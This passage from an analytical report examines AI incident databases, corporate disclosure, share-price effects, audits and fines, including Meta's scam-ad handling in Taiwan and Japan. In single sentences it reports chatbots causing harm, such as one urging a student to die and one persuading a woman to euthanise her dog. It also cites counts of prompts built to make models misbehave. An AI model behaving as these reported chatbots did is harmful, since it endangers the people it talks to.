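Most incidents hurt people who were not using the system. Individuals other than the user were the largest affected group, followed by society. With one exception, autonomy harms fell on people or organisations other than the user, such as someone whose voice a fraudster had copied. Political and economic harms fell on society, again with one exception. Only reputational harms tended to fall on users or developers.

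Li and colleagues found that problems in how people used the systems contributed to 301 incidents, or 60 per cent, including 198 cases of malicious use. Problems in development and testing contributed to 118 incidents, problems in design (mainly the collection of training data) to 112, and problems with a system's release to nine. An incident could have several causes. When a lawyer submitted a chatbot's invented court cases to a judge, for example, both the chatbot's error and the lawyer's failure to check contributed.

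These figures fit the economic argument that companies bear little of the harm to third parties, but they don't show that any company ranked such harm too low. In many cases of malicious use, the system did what its user asked, so a triager looking for model faults might never see a report. Only 13 incidents involved a failure of safeguards, and 19 involved prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it used an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, whose developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

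When a report didn't say whether anyone had come to harm, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible result. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they assumed the decision was wrong. Their counts therefore include harms that may not have happened.

The databases probably miss many incidents that caused harm. A fake video of a film star is easy to recognise and makes a good story, while a patient who follows bad advice from a chatbot may not tell anyone. The count of nine physical harms is therefore weak evidence that physical harm is rare. Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found, in contrast, that direct users suffered most of the harm. Selective news coverage could also explain part of this contrast. Li and colleagues attribute it to generative AI itself, which is plausible because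 generative AI makes impersonation so easy.

### Which incidents draw a response

Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have marked a report as a response if the company responsible for the system publicly acknowledges the incident in it. Richards and colleagues examined a copy of the database from March 2025, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Forty-eight incidents had at least one report marked as a response, and they studied all 638 reports on those incidents.

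Only five of the 163 marked reports on the 48 incidents contained an official, voluntary response from a developer or deployer (the organisation that puts a system into use). The others quoted a spokesperson whom a journalist had contacted, or described what parents, police or lawmakers had done. Some spokespeople blamed someone else. For example, when a hospital's sepsis-prediction system made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer pointed out that its customers could adjust the model.

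The official responses included a report on a security robot that had run into a 16-month-old boy, a statement from Google about Gemini's historical images, and a blog post from Microsoft about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Richards and colleagues noted that the companies could hardly have denied these incidents. The companies promised to improve but said almost nothing about what they had learned or would do differently.

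Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Responses were marked for roughly 4 per cent of incidents in which one company had both developed and deployed the system, and roughly 15 per cent of those in which the developer and deployer were both unknown. The first group made up 45 per cent of the database but 33 per cent of incidents with a marked response, while the second made up 9.4 per cent of the database and 29 per cent of incidents with a response.

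These responses came from other people because an unknown company can't issue a statement. Most of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, videos or recordings. At a high school in New Jersey, fake nude images of female students reportedly circulated in private chats. Parents organised meetings, police investigated, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on such images. The database has 21 marked responses to this incident, but none came from anyone who could fix the image generator.

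Other serious incidents drew little response even though the responsible parties were known:

- When another business deployed a large technology company's language model and it caused harm, Richards and colleagues found no response from the model's developer.
- When a government agency's use of AI harmed the public, they found one response, which covered two incidents. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Another incident in this group was the detention of an innocent man in Chicago for nearly a year, partly on evidence from a gunshot detection system.
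- When a large company harmed the users of its own system, responses were rare. In three of the seven incidents that had one, public authorities had held the company to account under existing law. In the rest, the company mostly made a statement or temporarily switched off a feature.

Richards and colleagues also suggest that organisations get better treatment than individual users. When Tay offended users, Microsoft wrote a blog post, but when Microsoft harmed an organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. A company that cared mainly about its business relationships might well behave this way. But this comparison rests on only two incidents, which differed in many other respects.

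### How news selection can create or hide a link

Comparing the response rates for severe and mild incidents can be badly misleading when the data come from the news. Suppose that two companies each have 200 severe failures and 800 mild ones. Company A responds publicly to 20 per cent of its failures, whether severe or mild. Company B responds to 60 per cent of its severe failures and 20 per cent of its mild ones.

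Journalists report half of the severe failures, whatever the company does. They usually report a mild failure only when the company apologises or withdraws a feature, so they report 30 per cent of the mild failures that get a response and 5 per cent of those that do not.

| | True response rate | Reported failures with a response | Reported failures without one | Response rate in the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
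| Company A, severe | 20% | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Company A, mild | 20% | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| Company B, severe | 60% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Company B, mild | 20% | 48 | 32 | 60% |

A researcher relying on news stories would wrongly conclude that Company A neglects severe failures and that Company B ignores severity. Collecting ten times as many stories wouldn't help, because the percentages would stay the same. The researcher would need to know how many failures of each kind journalists had missed, counting those the company responded to separately from those it didn't. Often only the company could supply those numbers.

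### Which harms companies describe to investors

Company filings avoid part of this problem, because companies listed in the United States must file them whether or not a journalist has noticed a failure. The filings must describe material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements in the filings. Allmendinger and colleagues used the filings to test whether harms to people also appear as risks to the business. Their study is the most direct test so far of where commercial and societal severity differ, although it measures what companies disclose rather than what they fix.

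#### How the study coded disclosure

The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. They used a language model to assign each incident one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or fraud, and to look for the same types in passages about AI in the filings. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the model's labels closely matched a human coder's (0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

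For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the filings in force when the incident began with the company's next annual or quarterly filing. They counted an incident as disclosed afterwards if the next filing named its type of risk, or if the company reported the incident itself.

| Risk type in filings before the incident? | Disclosed afterwards? | Label | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Covered | 845 (44.5%) |
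| No | Yes | Eventually disclosed | 99 (5.2%) |
| Yes | No | Dropped | 7 (0.4%) |
| No | No | Missed | 950 (50.0%) |

The label "covered" is generous, because an incident can qualify even if the company adds nothing about that type of risk to its filings. For example, Google's Gemini told a student to die in November 2024. Alphabet's annual filing from that January had already listed "harmful content" among the risks of AI, and its next one repeated the phrase, so the incident counts as covered, although Alphabet wrote nothing new about threatening messages. In 746 of the 845 covered incidents, the company left the relevant passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that type of risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

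Incidents whose risk type the company had not already disclosed in its filings are a better test of whether companies react. The company later disclosed the risk type in only 99 of these 1,049 cases (9 per cent). Companies began disclosing a new type of AI risk on 972 occasions. Nearly all of these came after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6 per cent came within a year after an incident of the same type at the same company. Companies seem to have responded more to general alarm about AI than to their own failures.

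#### Which harms were missing

| Type of harm | Share missed |
|---|---|
| System failures (errors, unreliable performance and attacks on the system) | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use | 55–64% each |
| Social system harms (damage to public information, disinformation and mass surveillance, and concentration of power) | 98% |

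Google's changes to its search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet did not mention this type of risk in its filings before or after the changes. More generally, company filings did not cover 41 per cent of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53 per cent of those that harmed groups, and 78 per cent of those that harmed society.

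Disclosure of system failures improved over time, but disclosure of social system harms barely changed. The share of system failures missing from filings fell from 61 per cent in 2016–19 to 19 per cent in 2024–26. For social system harms, the share was 99 per cent before 2024 and 96 per cent afterwards.

Allmendinger and colleagues explain the pattern much as the economic models would: people whose privacy a company violates can make it pay, but hardly anyone has a claim for damage to public information. Fraud falls in between. A deepfake advertisement on a social network mainly hurts the people it deceives, and American law largely shields the network from liability for what others post.

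Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often described only the danger to themselves. The matching passages named only the company as a victim for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in a category that covers AI safety and unreliable systems.

#### How much the study can prove

To test whether companies simply list a few risks that happen to match system failures more often, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. On average, 29 per cent of social system harms appeared in earlier filings in the shuffled data, compared with 1 per cent in the real data. The gap also persisted among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, so differences between companies can't explain most of it.

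The size of the gap depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. With 24 risk types, filings missed 98 per cent of social system harms and 33 per cent of system failures, a gap of 65 percentage points. With seven broad categories, the figure for social system harms fell to 58 per cent and the figure for system failures stayed the same, which leaves a gap of 25 points. The broad categories are arguably too lenient, because under them a warning that a chatbot may be inaccurate also counts as a warning about damage to public information.

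A risk's absence from a company's filings also doesn't prove that the company neglected it, or even that the harm cost the company little. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon disclosed no harm from AI in its filings before or after the incident. Injuries to employees can be expensive, but perhaps not expensive enough to matter to an investor in a company of Amazon's size. The law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so a company can legally leave out a grave harm to the public. The researchers saw what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost them.

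The sample is a poor guide to the companies that make the best-known chatbots. It leaves out Anthropic, TikTok, X and OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Five companies, including Tesla and Amazon, account for 76 per cent of the sample's incidents. Malicious use makes up 43 per cent of all 9,001 incidents but only 8 per cent of those in the comparison, often because nobody knew which company's system the culprit had used. The study therefore provides little evidence about the kind of harm Li and colleagues found most often.

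### Response, disclosure and repair

A company responds when it acknowledges a failure or acts on it in public, discloses when it tells investors or a regulator about the risk, and repairs when it makes the failure less likely or less harmful. It can do any one of these without the others.

In August 2023, Snapchat's chatbot posted a strange image to the app's Stories feature and alarmed some users. Snap confirmed that a software glitch had caused the post and said it had fixed the problem. In its quarterly filing that October, Snap warned of harmful and inaccurate AI output, a risk it had not mentioned in its last annual filing. Allmendinger and colleagues count the incident as eventually disclosed. But in the new passage Snap discussed an investigation of the chatbot by Britain's data protection regulator and did not mention the glitch, so it may well have written the same words if the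 glitch had never happened.

None of these studies separately recorded whether a company repaired a failure or how long the repair took. Li and colleagues recorded the type of output, the victims, the harm and the cause. Richards and colleagues looked at responses. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded when a harm began but not when it ended, and they used repairs only as one of several signs that a filing refers to an incident. The figures from these studies therefore can't show whether companies repair system failures sooner than social harms.

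Road safety rules produce better records. After an accident in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, and its report to the American regulator is dated 2 November. A similar record for chatbots would need the dates when the company learned of a failure and when the harm stopped. It would also have to include failures that no journalist had heard about.

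Some organisations are trying to collect more than the news provides. The non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can report incidents confidentially, but according to Anti-Corruption Report it is meant for malicious acts such as model tampering and voice cloning, so the dosing error would not belong there. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the non-profit Future Society for a national American database where companies could report incidents. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log what their agents do and give investigators the logs on request. Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even if reporting becomes compulsory, because a company may have kept too few logs to know what its system did.

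## Whether markets, publicity and fines change what gets fixed

A failure can lower a company's share price, bring it bad publicity or expose it to fines. Researchers have studied these pressures one at a time, but incident databases can't show what prompts a repair.

### Share prices after a failure

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a company's share price, after allowing for the movement of the market. Researchers first use past prices to work out how the share normally moves with the market. Suppose it moves by 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market. If the market falls by 1 per cent on the day a failure becomes public, the share should fall by 1.2 per cent. If it falls by 3 per cent instead, its abnormal return is −1.8 per cent. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days, often from the day before the news to the day after. For a company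 worth $50 billion, a total of −1.8 per cent is a loss of $900 million in market value.

A single event is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. A share that typically moves by 2 per cent a day for reasons unrelated to the market will typically move by about 3.5 per cent over three days, even without a scandal. Researchers therefore average over many events.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value on average, and by more in recent years. Accuracy failures cost the most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

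That order fits a commercial explanation. An inaccurate service is worth less to everyone who pays for it, while a biased one may mainly hurt people who don't, such as rejected job applicants. But the order compares averages for whole types of failure. A safety failure that injures one person and one that injures a thousand are the same type, so the order doesn't show whether investors react more to the second.

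Small companies' share prices fell by a larger percentage than large companies' did. This can be consistent with Polinsky and Shavell's view that market pressure is strongest on big firms with popular products, because a smaller percentage fall can still cost a large company more money. A 5 per cent fall takes $50 million off the value of a $1 billion company, while a 1 per cent fall takes $10 billion off the value of a $1 trillion company. If a repair costs both companies about the same, the large one has much more to gain from it.

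In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a much larger average loss of 21.04 per cent after AI incidents, but they studied only five American firms. Four losses of 5 per cent and one of 85 per cent would give almost the same average. The firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower operating cash flow than others. The incidents may have weakened them, or firms already in trouble may have been more prone to incidents.

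#### What cyber incidents suggest

Researchers have studied the share prices of hacked companies for over twenty years, and their results suggest caution in interpreting the AI figures. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues identified 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022 from 106,248 news headlines. The average loss was between 0.7 and 0.9 per cent, depending on the method. Earlier researchers had found similar losses and usually called them statistically significant, but Maréchal and colleagues disagreed for two reasons.

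Hacked companies tend to resemble each other, so their share prices often move together for reasons unrelated to the hacking. This means 48 of them provide less evidence than 48 unrelated companies would. The average correlation in one version of the analysis was only 0.012, but even that widens the margin of error by a factor of √(1 + 47 × 0.012), or about 1.25. Share prices also become more volatile when there is news, so a margin of error based on quiet days is too narrow.

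In that version, the average loss was 0.84 per cent, and the test statistic was 2.6 in size, above the usual threshold of about 2. Correcting for the correlation reduced it to 2.1, and correcting for the volatility as well reduced it to 1.2. The estimated loss stayed the same, but it could now easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with hacking causing shareholders no average loss, and also with an average loss considerably larger than 0.84 per cent.

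Data breaches were the exception, with an average loss of about 1.3 per cent. Maréchal and colleagues tested eleven types of incident, so one might have passed a lenient test by chance. But a 2003 study also found significant losses only when attackers reached confidential data, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The average loss from a data breach was $1.9 billion and the median was $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total.

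The direct costs of a breach, like the fall in market value, can be small. Maréchal and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 12,000 cyber incidents in which the median cost was $170,000, about what a company typically spends on computer security in a year. A manager who expects a loss of that size has little financial reason to spend much more on prevention.

#### Bard's mistake about a telescope

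In February 2023, Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard credited the telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, but another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake made the news.

The error could do little harm, since anyone misled by it would have been slightly wrong about the history of astronomy. But Google gave a presentation on its AI plans the same day that disappointed some investors, and Microsoft had demonstrated a chatbot for its rival search engine the day before. Investors were probably reconsidering whether Google would keep its hold on internet search, and the mistake gave them a reason to doubt it. A more harmful error, such as a wrong drug dose, might not have moved any share price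 if it came from a chatbot that nobody expected to make money.

The size of such a fall is also hard to measure. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) points out that AI news about one company can move its whole industry, including the index that researchers use as a benchmark. Suppose a company makes up a fifth of an industry index. Its shares fall by 8 per cent, and the other companies' shares fall by 2 per cent because investors now doubt the whole technology, so the index falls by 3.2 per cent. If the share normally moves in line with the index, a researcher will attribute only 4.8 percentage points of the fall to the news.

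#### Do investors react to severity?

None of these results relates a company's loss to how badly the failure hurt people. In *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, Ostertág and Stanek measured share prices after companies made legally required filings about cyber incidents, and experimented with using a language model to rate how severe each incident was. A similar study could match the severity ratings in the MIT tracker of AI incidents to share prices and test whether investors react more strongly to worse harms.

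I expect a weak link at best, and none for harm to third parties, since Armour and colleagues found that British financial firms suffered no reputational loss when they wronged outsiders. The researcher would also have to include severe failures that got little coverage, because investors can't react to harm they haven't heard of.

Even a large fall in a company's share price wouldn't show that the company then fixed anything. In the case of Gemini's historical images, Google paused the feature before Alphabet's shares fell.

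### Naming companies in public

There is better evidence that publicity leads to repairs, because researchers have tested the same products before and after it.

In May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. The software guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The companies sell it to developers, who build it into their own products, so the people in the photographs are often third parties. Some earlier collections of test photographs had as few as 5 per cent darker-skinned faces, so a product could do well on them while failing badly on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced collection, in which 46 per cent of the people had darker skin and 45 per cent were women.

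They followed a procedure borrowed from computer security. They sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, without naming any of them in the text, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the original audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups. In August 2018, every product did worst on darker-skinned women.

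| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
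| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 18 and 30 percentage points. The comparison with the other two, Amazon and Kairos, is weaker than it looks because nobody tested them in 2017, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. With only five companies, other differences between them could also matter.

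The audit was a likely cause, however, because IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions. Each named company also knew that its competitors had received the same results, and it would look bad if it alone did not respond. Raji and Buolamwini think this rivalry is a reason to name several companies at once.

The repair also gave the companies a better product to sell, because overall accuracy improved along with accuracy for darker-skinned women. In the earlier formula, they gave up almost no revenue (G), and the publicity raised the reputational loss from doing nothing (R). The audit therefore suggests that publicity can draw attention to a neglected harm to third parties, but it doesn't show what happens when a repair would make a product less popular.

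The way errors are measured can also make a repair look more complete than it is. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women after its update, while the repeat audit found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. A developer who used the software's best guess every time would have got the higher rate.

Evidence of this kind is scarce for chatbots and image generators. Journalists sometimes check whether a promised repair has worked. In June 2026, they still found explicit images on the platform of Grok's developer. But they rarely compare the company with one that received no publicity. In a stronger test, researchers would ask six chatbots the same questions, publish the results for three chosen at random, and ask all six new questions several months later. They would have to keep quiet about serious failures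 in the other three during those months, which might be hard to justify if the failures were dangerous.

### Disclosure and patching speed

Researchers have much larger samples for ordinary software flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to study how quickly vendors released patches. Once a flaw was public, the chance that the vendor would release a patch at any given moment was nearly two and a half times as high. For example, if a vendor had a 4 per cent chance of patching a secret flaw in any week, a patch would take 25 weeks on average. Disclosure would raise that chance to nearly 10 per cent and cut the average to about ten weeks.

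The patching model predicts this direction. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster, so they didn't respond only to whether a flaw was public.

Studies of how quickly vendors patch flaws have to include the flaws that are never patched, because leaving them out would make vendors look faster than they are. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to account for patients who are still alive when a study ends. A flaw that remains unpatched after 200 days counts as evidence that its repair takes at least 200 days. A study of AI failures would need the same method, because many failures have no repair date.

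It isn't clear how well these results apply to AI. Severity ratings for software flaws are mostly technical, so a vendor that patches severe flaws quickly might still be slow to fix a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

### Fines that exceed profits

The clearest evidence on legal costs comes from Taiwan, where Meta compared the cost of obeying a law with the cost of breaking it, according to internal documents described in Reuters articles collected by The Pulitzer Prizes.

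In 2023, after a sharp rise in advertisements for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Regulators also wanted Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did too little over the following months to satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they told Meta to verify all advertisers, and threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran.

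Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

Taiwan set its fine per scam ad, which probably mattered as much as the amount. By Meta's estimate, ads that broke its rules brought in $342 million a year in Taiwan, about 18 per cent of its advertising revenue there. At $180,000 each, 1,900 fines would have cancelled that income, and every additional scam ad could bring another fine. A single large settlement, such as those Meta expected elsewhere, doesn't have this effect, because a company that has accepted it will pay $1 billion pays nothing extra for running one more scam ad.

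Taiwan has collected very little money. It fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations. The largest fine was NT$15 million (about $512,000, or $22,000 a case) for 23 cases in which Meta gave incomplete information about advertisers, according to TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025). Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues* reports an earlier fine of NT$1 million in May. The totals may be small because the threat worked and Meta mostly obeyed, or because the regulator was lenient.

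#### How much fraud did verification prevent?

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that its stricter rules had reduced investment scam ads by 96 per cent and ads impersonating people by 94 per cent over the past year. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29 per cent in the places that required it.

The two figures could both be accurate. The ministry counted particular kinds of scam, including the investment scams that had prompted the law, while Meta's figure was for scam ads generally. The ministry's figure also covers a longer period, during which Taiwan built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, opened a website where people could report fraud, and worked with companies to detect scams. Of 1,000 scam ads, a 29 per cent cut would leave 710 and a 96 per cent cut would leave 40. These measures, or fraudsters' slower reactions to the new rules,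 would have to account for the difference of 670.

Meta's lower figure is probably the better estimate of verification's short-run effect on its own. It fits with the company's finding that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Many fraudsters evidently had real or forged documents to show.

#### Ads that moved abroad

Some of the blocked ads reached people in other countries instead. Advertisers on Meta's platforms often target several countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the ads more often in the advertiser's remaining countries. Staff noted in March 2025 that this moved the revenue to those countries and that the same "would go for harm as well."

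Taiwan's figures are therefore weak evidence of the total amount of fraud. If verification keeps 290 scam ads out of Taiwan but 200 of them run elsewhere, the worldwide total falls by only 90. The ads that run elsewhere also return some of the lost revenue to Meta, which makes obeying the law cheaper and gives the company less reason to stop the fraudsters altogether.

A Reuters reporter saw the border between the two regimes in November 2025, when he placed ads promising a return of 10 per cent a week. Meta's system wouldn't let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification. The ads ran in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil and reached more than 20,000 people. He had told the agencies that placed them that he meant to break Meta's rules. (Meta's software offered to improve the ads with AI, suggesting the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?")

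Penalties still vary widely between countries. According to Reuters, Meta risks no fine for running scam ads in Britain, but in Australia it could pay up to A$50 million for failing to detect them. If scam ads go wherever a platform will accept them, fines in one country may shift some fraud to countries without fines.

Meta's staff saw that this could eventually lead regulators in those countries to act against the company as well, and argued that only worldwide verification would reduce fraud rather than move it elsewhere. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90 per cent. So a large advertising company could verify its advertisers without every government forcing it to. Meta's staff worried that Google was raising the standard regulators expected of everyone.

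Fines also give a company a reason to prevent the law that would impose them. Meta's internal "playbook", which Carrier Management (2025) also described, explained how to delay compulsory advertiser verification. A year before an expected law, Meta would offer regulators a voluntary scheme and ask for time to try it. After six months, it would verify only new and risky advertisers. If verification became compulsory anyway, staff were to seek an extension. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. Even if the documents are accurate, some of these tactics involved real checks on the riskiest advertisers, which may have protected people.

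### Repairing what outsiders can see

Publicity and fines can only address what people outside the company can observe. A company may therefore shift effort from the most harmful failures to the most visible ones, and leave the public no safer.

In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, many of which used AI-generated celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser. The regulators were checking Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads it runs. Meta's staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often used to look for scams there, then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. In the last week, they found fewer than 100 such ads, and none in the final four days. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing,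 and Japan didn't require Meta to verify every advertiser.

Stone said this was not misleading, since Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. He is right that scammers could no longer cheat anyone with the deleted ads, and ads using the celebrity names that regulators searched for may well have fooled the most people.

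But the searches were no longer a fair sample. If Meta was running 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches would have found 500 of them, deleting those 500 would remove only 5 per cent of the scam ads but make it look as if they had all gone. Meta's staff described their aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making them "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called this "regulatory theater".

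Meta then compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries. It also made the library show only active ads by default, which hid the scams it had already removed, and it rechecked every ad that turned up in a new search. Rechecking ads is useful, but it again protects best against the scams that investigators are most likely to look for.

The companies in the face analysis audit may have done something similar without intending to mislead anyone. They improved at the task the audit tested, guessing whether a face was male or female. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms, most of the industry's, on a different task: deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A false match can lead to an arrest, so this failure is probably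 more harmful than the gender errors that made the headlines.

IBM's efforts to make its software fairer also caused a new problem. It built a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose owners had not agreed to help train face recognition. These owners were third parties too, and the audit didn't measure harm to their privacy.

Publicity and fines can still be useful. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women, and Taiwan had fewer scam ads. The objection is strongest when a company knows exactly what outsiders will check and can fix only that. Buolamwini and Gebru withheld their photograph collection from the companies during the study, though they had published enough detail for someone to build a similar one. Japan's regulators could have sampled ads at random from everything Meta was showing in the country instead of using obvious search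 terms.

If a newspaper prints 20 questions about drug doses that a chatbot answered badly, the developer can correct those 20 answers in an afternoon and leave the chatbot's answers about thousands of other drug pairs unchanged. An inspector who repeats the newspaper's questions will then find nothing wrong. New questions could reveal a mistake, but because the errors are so rare, the inspector would probably have to ask many thousands.
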